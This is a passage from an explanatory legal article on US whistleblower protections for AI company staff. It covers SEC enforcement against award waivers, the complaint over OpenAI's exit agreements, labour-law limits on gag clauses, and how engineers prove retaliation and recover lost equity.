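The building products distributor BlueLinx added a waiver of whistleblower awards to all its severance agreements in 2013, nearly two years after the rule took effect. Staff who refused the waiver risked losing their severance pay and other benefits. BlueLinx paid a $265,000 penalty, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). It also had to rewrite the agreements and try to contact former employees to tell them they could report to the SEC and keep any award.

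In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, would pay $225,000 for requiring departing employees to waive whistleblower awards. Monolith was privately held, and an SEC official said that private companies must follow the rule too. The rule therefore applies to OpenAI, although most of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection does not. A private company can defraud the investors who buy its shares, and its staff may be the only people who know about it.

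A year later the SEC settled with seven public companies on one day. Their penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1,386,000 and totaled more than $3 million, according to HR Law Watch's *SEC Announces Settlements with Seven Public Companies for Violations of Exchange Act* (2024). The SEC objected to the award waivers all seven had used, even though the agreements expressly allowed people to file complaints with government agencies, as Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* explains. Two of the companies had also restricted what outside consultants could disclose.

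The SEC considers award waivers an impediment to reporting. It reasons that Congress offered the awards because people need an incentive to take the risk of reporting, so waiving them makes reports less likely. A company could argue that a waiver does not "impede" anyone from communicating, because the person who signs it can still call the SEC.

Two defence lawyers point out on the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight that the companies have all settled, so no court has decided who is right. A federal court in New York has rejected a different argument, that the SEC exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person", according to National Law Review. The SEC's reading fits the programme's purpose well but stretches the word "communicating", so a company that fought a case might have a reasonable chance of winning. Few companies have much reason to fight, because settling usually costs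 less than a lawsuit.

### How the penalties compare with the pay

The number of people who signed is public for four of the cases. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* gives the number for Monolith, and the SEC gave the numbers for the other three.

| Company | Year of settlement | People who signed | Penalty | Penalty per person |
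|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuStar | 2016 | At least 246 | $180,000 | About $730 |
| Monolith | 2023 | 22 | $225,000 | About $10,200 |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | About 400 | $10 million | About $25,000 |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | About 148 | $148,000 | About $1,000 |

The figure for D. E. Shaw is somewhat too high, because its penalty also covered the employment agreements that other staff had signed.

Even $25,000 is small compared with deferred pay worth millions. An AI company might offer an engineer earning $280,000 a year six months' pay, or $140,000, to sign a release. A $1,000 penalty would add less than 1% to the cost of her signature, and the company would owe it only if the SEC found out.

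The people who signed the agreements also receive nothing from the penalties. Foot Locker's penalty went to the US Treasury. Someone who reported its agreements to the SEC could not have received an award either, because the penalty was far below the $1 million threshold.

NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement* proposes treating each silencing contract as a separate violation, with a penalty of $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each. Foot Locker would then have owed about $76 million or $165 million for a clause that it apparently never enforced. Any company would take penalties that large seriously, but it would also have a strong reason to challenge them in court, where a judge could reject the SEC's broad reading of the rule.

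Small penalties have changed some companies' behaviour. D. E. Shaw sent its 2017 email because of the SEC's earlier cases, and Foot Locker began removing its waiver before the SEC contacted it. But the seven companies penalised in 2024 had used a type of clause that the SEC publicly condemned in 2016. The rule probably works best on companies that copied a bad clause from an old template and have no strong reason to keep it. It is a much weaker deterrent for companies that badly want former staff to stay silent.

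### Foot Locker and enforcement since 2025

Between July 2020 and June 2024, the sports retailer Foot Locker used about 148 separation agreements in which the signer gave up "any award of monetary or other benefits" from a government proceeding, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). The signers included senior executives and staff in finance, legal, supply chain and operations.

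The SEC penalised Foot Locker on 22 May 2026 even though the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had stayed silent because of it. Foot Locker had also cooperated with the investigation and had started to phase the waiver out in March 2024, although it missed some templates until June. It no longer had public shareholders because Dick's Sporting Goods had bought it in 2025. Pillsbury adds that there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors.

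This was the first settlement of its kind since January 2025 and the first under Paul Atkins, the SEC chair appointed by President Trump, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much it means. Regulatory Oversight sees clear continuity with the previous SEC and expects more cases. Debevoise thinks the present SEC may bring fewer cases but will still pursue wording it considers clearly unlawful. It also thinks $1,000 per agreement could become a standard rate.

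Debevoise's reading fits the evidence better. After bringing seven cases in one day in 2024, the SEC brought one in about sixteen months, and that case concerned a type of clause it had been penalising for a decade. A company that still uses an award waiver should expect the SEC to act if it sees the waiver. It is less clear that the present SEC would pursue a vaguer restriction, such as a non-disparagement clause that does not mention regulators.

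The order also did not require Foot Locker to try to contact the affected former employees, although the SEC had required this of BlueLinx and NeuStar. Unless Foot Locker told them voluntarily, some of the 148 may still believe they cannot accept an award.

### Reports that the rule does not cover

The rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it does not help an engineer who wants to warn another agency, a journalist, a member of Congress or an outside safety researcher about a dangerous model.

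Even if she tries to present the danger as a fraud on investors, the connection is often weak. A company that tells investors its models carry serious risks, as many AI companies do, may not have misled anyone about a particular dangerous model.

In practice, staff get somewhat more freedom than the rule's text requires, because companies rarely write an exception for the SEC alone. D. E. Shaw's new employment agreement lets staff give confidential information to any regulator or government agency about possible violations of any law or regulation, without telling the firm. Davis Polk recommends an exception for voluntary reports to government agencies about violations of federal law, with no duty to notify the company. An engineer with such an exception in her contract could report a breach of export controls, for example. But the usual wording covers violations of law, so she would still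 have no clear permission to report a danger that doesn't involve one. Gitau and colleagues' proposal for an AI version of the rule is meant to provide that permission.

Also, only the SEC can enforce the rule. To recover severance she lost by refusing to sign, an employee would need her own claim under a retaliation statute or contract law.

### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had written to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and the Washington Post published the letter on 13 July. His firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

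- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
- Staff had to waive payments that Congress had intended for whistleblowers.

If the agreements contained these terms, the SEC had a strong case. It had already penalised NeuStar for the first kind of clause, D. E. Shaw for something close to the second, and BlueLinx for the fourth. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Neither point is a complete defence, since D. E. Shaw also had a protective policy and Foot Locker had removed its clause.

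The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, penalise the company for each improper one and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. The last request might have mattered most to former employees, who had received differently worded emails from OpenAI about which promises still bound them.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, took up the complaint. After his staff had spoken twice with the company's staff, Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 1 August and asked for answers by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked about any SEC investigations of the company, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had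 granted it. The question about permission was well chosen because OpenAI's records would show whether staff had believed they needed its consent.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements, and OpenAI does not seem to have published answers to Senator Chuck Grassley's questions. Grassley's office still described the illegal restrictions as "alleged" in a 2025 statement about his AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have closed the matter, still be working on it or never have opened a formal investigation. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, which would give it until spring 2029 for agreements signed just before OpenAI changed its terms.

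A penalty might not be large. If about 500 people signed, as the rough estimate on LessWrong suggested, the penalty would be $500,000 at the Foot Locker rate, which is less than the median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer. At D. E. Shaw's rate, it would be $12.5 million.

### McLaren Macomb and the right to discuss working conditions

American labour law gives some staff a second protection against silencing clauses. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives both union and non-union employees the right to act together to improve their pay and working conditions, and to discuss those conditions with each other and with outsiders.

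McLaren Macomb, a hospital in Michigan, offered severance pay to eleven employees it was laying off during the Covid-19 pandemic if they agreed to keep the agreement confidential and not disparage the hospital. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering severance on such broad terms. The Board reasoned that the clauses could stop people from discussing their working conditions or helping the Board investigate. It overruled two decisions from 2020 that had allowed similar terms, according to Axley's *Will the New NLRB Sever from Severance Agreement Precedents on Gag Clauses?*.

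Like Rule 21F-17, the decision applies even if the employer never enforces the clause. It also covers some speech that the rule doesn't, since an employee can use her Section 7 rights by talking to a journalist. But it protects only non-supervisory staff (Thompson Coburn, 2026). An engineer with authority to hire or discipline people is usually a supervisor, so the head of a safety team may have no protection while the people who report to her do.

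The decision also protects discussion of working conditions, but not of products. An engineer who says her team works unsafe hours is probably exercising her Section 7 rights. If she says the company's model helps people make weapons, she probably is not, unless she can connect the problem to how she and her colleagues are treated at work. An AI company could therefore comply by exempting talk about pay and conditions from its non-disparagement clause while still forbidding criticism of its models.

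Unlike the SEC, the NLRB cannot fine an employer, but it can order the company to stop using the clause and to compensate people for losses. An employee generally has six months to file a charge, so someone who signs a bad agreement and learns about the decision a year later may be too late.

*McLaren Macomb* may soon be overturned. In February 2025 the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew a memo on enforcing the decision strictly, including against agreements already signed. Perkins Coie (2026) explains that this changed the agency's priorities but not the law. In April 2026 the Board applied the decision again in *Prime Communications* because it lacked the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports that an NLRB judge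 relied on the decision the following month in a case against Detrex Corporation.

The Board gained a third Republican member on 17 August 2026, which gave opponents of the decision enough votes to overturn it, according to Brightmine (2026). Nine days later the general counsel, Crystal Carey, issued a memo listing the precedents she wanted the Board to overturn. She is asking it to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in the *Valley Radiology* case, as Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* reports. The new majority made its first move against a Biden-era precedent on 23 September, in a case about misconduct during union activity, according to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026).

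*McLaren Macomb* was still the law at the end of September, but an engineer offered a severance agreement should check whether the Board has since ruled in *Valley Radiology*. Such a ruling would not affect Rule 21F-17, which the SEC enforces separately.

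## Proving that a loss of pay was retaliation

Apart from the laws written for AI staff, an engineer in California who has lost a bonus or shares can claim retaliation under three main laws: section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code.

The case of Trevor Murray, a research strategist whom the bank UBS dismissed in 2012, shows the steps of a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. According to the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the judge told jurors that Murray had to prove that he made a protected disclosure, that UBS knew about it, that UBS took a harmful action against him, and that the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action. UBS could still win by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway. The other two routes follow broadly similar steps.

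### What she reported, and to whom

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, of violations of any SEC rule, and of violations of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The victims need not be shareholders. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates retaliation complaints under the act, gives the example of an employee who reported that his unit was deliberately overbilling clients. If an engineer at a listed AI company reports that salespeople are lying to a hospital about a model's safety tests, she may be reporting wire fraud.

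OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018) explains that a whistleblower must actually believe there is a violation, and that a reasonable person with her training and experience could believe it too. She can be wrong, and she doesn't have to name a law or write anything down. But her report must be specific enough for the company to investigate. "I don't trust our safety numbers" is probably too vague, but "we left the failed test runs out of our annual report" is specific enough.

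Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee's report of suspected misconduct only if she made it to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the section did not protect two auditors who had talked to a newspaper.

Section 1102.5 covers a much wider range of subjects. It protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of any federal, state or local law, and she can tell any government agency, her manager or a colleague who could investigate. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that it protects her even if the person she told already knew about the violation. This helps employees at AI companies, where the safety team may have already seen the same test results. But the section does not protect an employee who reports a danger she has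 no reason to think is illegal.

### Dodd-Frank and the need to tell the SEC first

Paul Somers was a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres. The company dismissed him in 2014, shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC. He missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

Dodd-Frank bans retaliation against "a whistleblower", which the U.S. Code (2010) defines to include only people who give the SEC information about a securities violation. Somers pointed out that the ban also mentions disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include reports to a manager. The SEC had adopted a rule consistent with his reading, and the Second and Ninth Circuits agreed with him.

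In February 2018, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Somers, holding that Dodd-Frank does not protect someone who has not reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. Justice Ginsburg called the law's definition of "whistleblower" "clear and conclusive", according to the ABA Journal. Older summaries that describe Dodd-Frank as protecting purely internal reports are therefore wrong.

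Ginsburg explained that the ruling still protects someone who reports both to the SEC and to her manager, even if the company punishes her for the internal report and doesn't know about the SEC report. The SEC's 2020 rule, quoted by the law firm Jackson Lewis, requires her to report to the SEC in writing and before the retaliation. An engineer who plans to tell her manager about a possible fraud is therefore better protected if she writes to the SEC first.

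An employee who reports a problem only to her company has no Dodd-Frank retaliation claim if it dismisses her for doing so. This makes it riskier to follow the usual advice to raise a problem internally first.

### Whether the employer knew

Companies often divide decisions about pay among several people. A manager recommends a bonus, a committee approves it, and someone in finance draws up the list for a share sale. The person who signs the final list may know nothing about the whistleblower's disclosure.

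During deliberations, Murray's jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who had contributed to it, even passively, by not fighting for him. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about his report had affected the decision because of that report. Under that approach, a company can still be liable when a committee didn't know about an employee's report, if a manager who did know gave the employee a low rating because of it and the rating affected the committee's decision.

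An anonymous report may protect the engineer from retaliation at first, but it makes this step harder. If her manager later guesses that she wrote it and cuts her bonus, she has to prove that he guessed. California's law helps her because it also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes has reported, or may report, a violation.

### Which losses of money count

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company may not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass, or in any other manner discriminate against" a whistleblower in the terms of her employment, according to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The list does not mention bonuses or shares. Courts have borrowed a test from *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a case about sex discrimination at a railway, and ask whether the employer's act might well have discouraged a reasonable worker from complaining.

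The railway suspended Sheila White without pay for 37 days, then reinstated her with full back pay. The Supreme Court held that the suspension still counted as retaliation, because many people would hesitate to complain if it could cost them a month's income. The same reasoning should cover a company that delays a payment or a share sale, even if the employee eventually gets all her money.

**Refusing a bonus** can be retaliation even if the company had no duty to pay one. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), another discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot discriminate in providing a benefit of employment, even if it could lawfully have chosen not to offer that benefit at all. The fact that bonuses are discretionary is therefore a poor defense to a retaliation claim, though it is a good one to a contract claim. The employee still has to show that she would otherwise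 have received the money, which is easier if everyone else on her team got 20% of salary than if bonuses varied widely.

A missed vesting date usually results from an earlier harmful act, such as a dismissal, and the deadline to complain can run from that earlier act. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), a college refused a professor tenure and gave him a final one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that his time to complain began when the college told him its decision, not when the job ended. Suppose a company tells an engineer on 5 January that her job will end on 1 October, a month before a large block of her shares vests. Her 180 days to complain under Sarbanes-Oxley would end on 4 July, before she had lost any shares.

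**Exclusion from a tender offer** is less certain, and there seems to be no leading ruling on it. The company could argue that it was dealing with her as a shareholder and that selling shares is not a term of her employment. She could reply that she received the shares as pay and that the company invited her colleagues because they worked there. *Hishon* supports her, and a ban on selling $2 million of shares would discourage most people from reporting. She probably has the better argument while she still works at the company.

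A threat can be unlawful even if the company never carries it out, because both Sarbanes-Oxley and the U.S. Code's *Protection of whistleblowers* (2020), which contains Dodd-Frank's ban, list threats as a separate form of retaliation. If an engineer reports a fraud and her manager tells her to "think about your equity", she may already have a claim. But the threat must be a response to a protected disclosure. OpenAI threatened to cancel the equity units of all departing staff who refused to sign its exit agreement, whether or not they had made a disclosure, so most of them could not have called the threat retaliation.

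### Losses after she has left

OSHA's rules define "employee" to include former employees, which should cover an engineer whose former employer blocks her from a share sale. But courts do not have to accept an agency's reading of a statute, and in *Digital Realty* the Supreme Court rejected the SEC's.

The False Claims Act protects people who report fraud against the government, but courts have disagreed about whether its similar wording covers former employees. Debbi Potts resigned from a company that ran colleges and received $7,000 in return for a promise not to disparage it. She later complained to the college's accreditor, and the company sued to get the money back. In 2018 the Tenth Circuit held that the act's ban on retaliation did not protect her, because she had already left when the company sued. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit held in another case that the act does protect former employees.

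The Sixth Circuit's view makes more sense where so much pay arrives after people leave. If the Tenth Circuit's reading applied to Sarbanes-Oxley, a company could wait until a whistleblower resigned and then withhold her money with much less legal risk.

### Murray and the contributing-factor standard

Federal rules required Murray to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor told him not to upset the traders. Around the time of the second complaint, the supervisor recommended removing Murray, though he had recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed Murray about a month later and said it was cutting jobs. In 2017 a jury awarded him $903,300.

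The Second Circuit overturned the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Justice Sotomayor wrote that an employer violates the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even if it bears them no ill will. For example, an engineer might report a problem, and her manager might then leave her off a list for share awards because the executives she criticised have to approve it and he wants to avoid an argument. The employer could not defend that decision by showing that the manager likes her.

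A whistleblower still has to prove that her report contributed to the loss of pay. The standard is low, since the report need only be one of several causes. An engineer meets it if she shows that she lost a $100,000 bonus partly because she reported a fraud, even if a missed deadline was also a reason. Under section 510 of ERISA, by contrast, she would have to prove that the company meant to interfere with her benefits.

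UBS then challenged another part of the trial judge's instructions, which defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In February 2025 the Second Circuit overturned the verdict again, by two votes to one. Judge Park wrote that whistleblowing must actually help cause the dismissal. He thought the trial judge's wording could have let jurors rule for Murray because whistleblowing generally tends to get people dismissed, or because it had an irrelevant effect, such as leading UBS to consult a lawyer before dismissing him.

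Judge Pérez, dissenting, thought no reasonable juror would have misread the words that way. Neither side had argued at trial about what usually happens to whistleblowers, and the jurors' question had been about who at UBS made the decision. Her account of this jury is more convincing than the majority's. But the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so the majority had reason to worry about small errors.

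Claims Journal (2025) reported that UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 or another $1.77 million for legal bills. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026) reports that the trial judge ordered a full retrial on 19 February 2026, then dismissed the case three weeks later because the two sides had settled. Murray had first sued in 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026).

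The exact test still depends on where an employee sues. The Second Circuit covers New York, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the "tends to affect" wording in a case under a railway safety law. The difference will rarely decide a case with strong evidence, but it could matter when the only evidence is timing.

Timing is also harder to use as evidence of retaliation for pay than for dismissal. A company can dismiss someone any day, but it may set bonuses once a year and hold share sales even less often. If an employee misses a share sale eight months after her report, the connection looks weak unless she points out that it was the first sale since the report.

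### "We would have done it anyway"

Once the employee has shown that her part of the case is more likely than not true, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This higher standard requires the employer to show that its account is highly probable. The Supreme Court described the question as how the company would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had not reported anything.

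An employer's best evidence that a loss of pay was not retaliation is a written rule that it adopted before the whistleblower's report and applied to everyone. If a company has always excluded people with less than two years' service from share sales, an engineer with eighteen months' service will probably lose her retaliation claim. She will probably win if the company let a colleague with the same service sell.

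The size of the cut matters too. Suppose a company cuts an engineer's bonus from $100,000 to $70,000 but can prove only that her work justified a cut to $85,000. It has not proved that it would have taken the *same* action without her report, so its defence should fail under the statute's wording.

An employer can also win without proving this defence. If jurors see only a 40% chance that an employee's report contributed to her loss of pay, she has not proved that it did, however weak the employer's explanation is. The Second Circuit reasoned in 2025 that the jury's rejection of UBS's defence did not prove that Murray's report had contributed to his dismissal.

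California uses the same two steps for section 1102.5, as its Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). The case concerned a paint salesman who had reported that his supervisor wanted slow-selling paint tinted the wrong colour so the company would not have to buy it back. Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation "because of" a report and lacks the contributing-factor wording, so an employer can argue that the employee must prove she would have kept the money if she had not reported.

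### California's 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, California's SB 497 has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same rule to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which already uses the contributing-factor standard.

If an engineer reports a violation on 1 March and the company cancels her bonus on 15 May, she does not have to prove at the start that the two are connected. The company must produce evidence of a lawful reason. If the company instead cancels the bonus on 1 July, she has to prove the connection herself, although she can still win.

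The presumption is most useful against a quick dismissal. It helps less with bonuses and share sales, because many of those decisions come more than 90 days after a report. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank | California, section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Staff of listed companies and, in some cases, of their contractors | Staff of listed or private companies who have reported to the SEC in writing | Employees in California, at listed or private companies |
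| What they can report | Certain frauds and violations of SEC rules | Possible securities violations | Suspected violations of any law |
| Deadline | 180 days | Usually six years | Three years to sue, or one year to complain to the state Labor Commissioner |
| Where the claim starts | OSHA | Federal court | Court or the Labor Commissioner |
| Can an earlier agreement force arbitration? | No | Usually | Usually |

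The 180-day deadline for complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley runs from when the retaliation happens or when the employee learns of it, according to OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2015). If a company quietly leaves someone off the invitations to a share sale, that person may therefore have longer to complain. The employment law firm Zuckerman Law warns that the deadline applies separately to each harmful act. A timely complaint about a bonus lost in December cannot revive a claim about a demotion the previous January.

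The six-month deadline for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley claim is short for someone who has lost her job and may be negotiating severance. If the talks continue past the deadline, she can no longer bring the claim. If she files in time and the Labor Department has not reached a final decision after 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

Many companies make new staff agree to settle any dispute through private arbitration. Arbitration has no jury, allows little chance to appeal, and is usually confidential, so an employee's colleagues may never learn what happened. In 2010 Congress banned such agreements for Sarbanes-Oxley claims, but not for retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank. Murray first sued under Dodd-Frank, and in 2014 a judge sent that claim to arbitration. He got his jury trial only because he also had a Sarbanes-Oxley claim.

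In 2019 the Second Circuit sent Erin Daly's Dodd-Frank claim against Citigroup to arbitration and dismissed her Sarbanes-Oxley claim because she had not completed the required steps at the Labor Department. California tried to ban employers from requiring arbitration agreements as a condition of a job, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled that federal law overrides the ban.

Staff at private AI companies mostly cannot use Sarbanes-Oxley, the only one of the three routes that guarantees a public hearing, so they are worse off in this respect than staff at listed companies.

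### An engineer shut out of a share sale

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a private AI company and owns $2 million in vested shares. On 2 March 2026, she tells the head of safety that a new model gives useful help to people making biological weapons. She adds that the company has told investors the model passed all its safety tests, when it failed two. On 2 November, the company tells her she cannot join its annual share sale, though everyone else on her team can.

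She probably has no Sarbanes-Oxley claim, because the company is private. If it were listed, she would have until 1 May 2027 to complain to OSHA.

She has no Dodd-Frank claim over this sale either, because she reported only to her employer. If she had also written to the SEC in March, she could have sued until November 2032. She can still write to the SEC about the misleading statement to investors. That would protect her if the company excluded her from next year's sale because of either report, but it would not help her with the sale she has missed.

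She can still bring a claim under section 1102.5, because lying to investors is illegal and she told someone with authority to investigate. She has until 2 November 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner and until 2 November 2029 to sue. The 90-day presumption ran out on 31 May 2026, so she must prove that her report contributed to the exclusion. The treatment of her teammates is good evidence, and so is the fact that this was the first sale since her report. She would also want to know who drew up the list and whether that person had heard about her report. If she signed an arbitration agreement when she joined, an arbitrator will probably decide the case.

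Her position would be weaker if she had resigned in June. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against "an employee" and does not specify whether that includes someone punished after leaving. The company could also say that it excludes all former staff, which would be a strong defence if true.

If she had not mentioned the statement to investors, she could not use any of the three routes unless releasing the model itself broke a law.

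## What a successful claimant recovers, including lost equity

An engineer who proves retaliation must also prove how much money she lost. She can calculate lost salary from her pay rate and the time she went unpaid, but shares are much harder to value. In one California case, the opposing experts' valuations of the same options differed by a factor of about 280.

### Getting the job back

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley (*18 U.S.C. § 1514A*) entitles a successful whistleblower to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". This includes her old job with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and "special damages" such as her legal fees.

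Reinstatement suits a whistleblower with a lot of unvested equity. If the company restores her old grant, her shares start vesting again and no court has to predict what they will be worth. OSHA generally must order a company to reinstate a dismissed whistleblower once the agency finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, without waiting for a full hearing.

A company can keep a whistleblower out for years even after a judge orders her reinstatement. In 2005 a Labor Department judge ordered Cardinal Bankshares, a small Virginia bank, to reinstate its former finance chief, David Welch. The bank had objected that relations were too hostile and that someone else now had his job, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2013). It did not take him back, and in 2007 the department's review board overturned the judge's ruling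 for Welch. An AI company could also object that reinstatement would give an engineer access to the secrets it accuses her of leaking.

### Back pay, front pay and legal fees

Back pay covers what the claimant lost between the retaliation and the judgment or reinstatement. In its 2015 manual, OSHA told investigators to include lost bonuses, benefits, rises and promotions (Keating, 2015, *OSHA Issues Revised Whistleblower Investigations Manual*). Investigators deduct her earnings from other jobs, minus the cost of finding and keeping those jobs, but not unemployment benefits. A court can also reduce the award if she made no reasonable effort to find comparable work.

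If reinstatement isn't practical, a claimant can ask for front pay, which covers earnings she will lose after the judgment. Awards vary widely. In *Perez v. Progenics Pharmaceuticals* (2016), a New York judge awarded $2,706,585, enough to cover the whistleblower until he reached retirement age, according to National Law Review. The former finance chief of SouthPeak, a video game publisher that had effectively closed, asked for five years' front pay and received none. She had assumed that she would have found an equally well-paid job immediately, and she offered no evidence for the five-year period, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2015).

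Sarbanes-Oxley also allows damages for emotional distress and harm to reputation, but these awards tend to be small compared with an AI engineer's equity. The SouthPeak judge cut the jury's award for distress to $100,000. A Halliburton employee received $30,000 after the company revealed that he had complained about its accounts.

Legal fees can exceed the rest of the award. Shawn and Lena Van Asdale, former lawyers at the slot-machine maker International Game Technology, sued the company in 2004. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit upheld their award of $2.2 million in damages and another $2.4 million for their lawyers, according to Zuckerman Law. They would have lost money on the case if they had had to pay those lawyers themselves.

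### Make whole or double?

Dodd-Frank gives a successful whistleblower reinstatement, legal costs and twice the back pay "otherwise owed", with interest. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it doesn't include a general requirement to make her whole. Gitau and colleagues point out that Dodd-Frank doesn't mention equity.

Dodd-Frank's doubled back pay is better for someone who lost only salary. If she lost $500,000, she recovers $1 million under Dodd-Frank. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she recovers $500,000 and perhaps something for distress. If she instead lost $200,000 in salary and $1 million in shares, she could recover $1.2 million under Sarbanes-Oxley. Under Dodd-Frank, she would recover $2.4 million if "back pay" includes the shares, and only $400,000 if it doesn't.

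A claimant also has to report to the SEC first to qualify for doubled back pay. Bio-Rad Laboratories dismissed its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, after he told the company about possible foreign bribery. A jury awarded him $2.96 million in back pay and stock compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, according to the ABA Journal's *Former general counsel's award of nearly $8M upheld*. The trial court doubled the $2.96 million. While Bio-Rad's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty*. The Ninth Circuit then removed the doubling in *Sanford Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc* (2019), reducing his award by nearly $3 million, because he had reported only internally.

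The Ninth Circuit also found an error in the jury instructions on Sarbanes-Oxley. Wadler kept the rest of his award because he had a separate claim under California law, which lets employees sue if they are fired for a reason that violates public policy. Employees of private companies can bring this claim, and it allows punitive damages, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not. It may be worth more than either federal law to an OpenAI engineer fired after reporting a crime.

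### When the company withholds vested shares

If a company wrongly cancels an engineer's vested shares, she does not have to show that she would have stayed at the company, because she had already completed the required service. A court can order the company to return the shares or pay her what they were worth. In *Bertero v. National General* (1967), a California court let the employer choose between extending an employee's cancelled options and paying damages. Returning the shares avoids an argument about their price, but it leaves her worse off if the price has fallen after the date when she would have sold them.

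An employee's loss from being excluded from a tender offer is harder to value because she still owns the shares. Delaware's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Duncan v. TheraTx* (2001), where a company had wrongly stopped shareholders from selling. It measured the loss as the highest price within a reasonable time after the restriction began, minus the average price after it ended. Suppose a company keeps an engineer from selling $2 million of shares. If they are worth $1.2 million when she can sell, she has lost $800,000. If they are worth $6 million, she has lost nothing on this measure and would have to claim for the harm the delay caused, such as interest on a loan she took out in the meantime.

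### Shah v. Skillz

Gautam Shah joined Skillz, a mobile games company, in 2015. He received a salary of $160,000 and options to buy shares at 34 cents each, which vested over four years. When the company ran short of money in late 2016, he gave up $62,000 a year in cash for 21,000 more options.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), Shah asked for a promotion and more pay in January 2018, then forwarded a consultant's confidential report to his personal email. Two days later Skillz searched his messages, found the report and dismissed him for theft without asking him to explain. Under the company's share plan, anyone dismissed for cause lost all their options, including vested ones, so Shah lost 60,086 vested options.

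Skillz listed on the stock market in December 2020, and its shares opened at $17.89. At the trial the following year, the jury found that Shah had not acted dishonestly and that Skillz had used the accusation as a pretext to keep his options. The two sides then disagreed about which date's share price to use:
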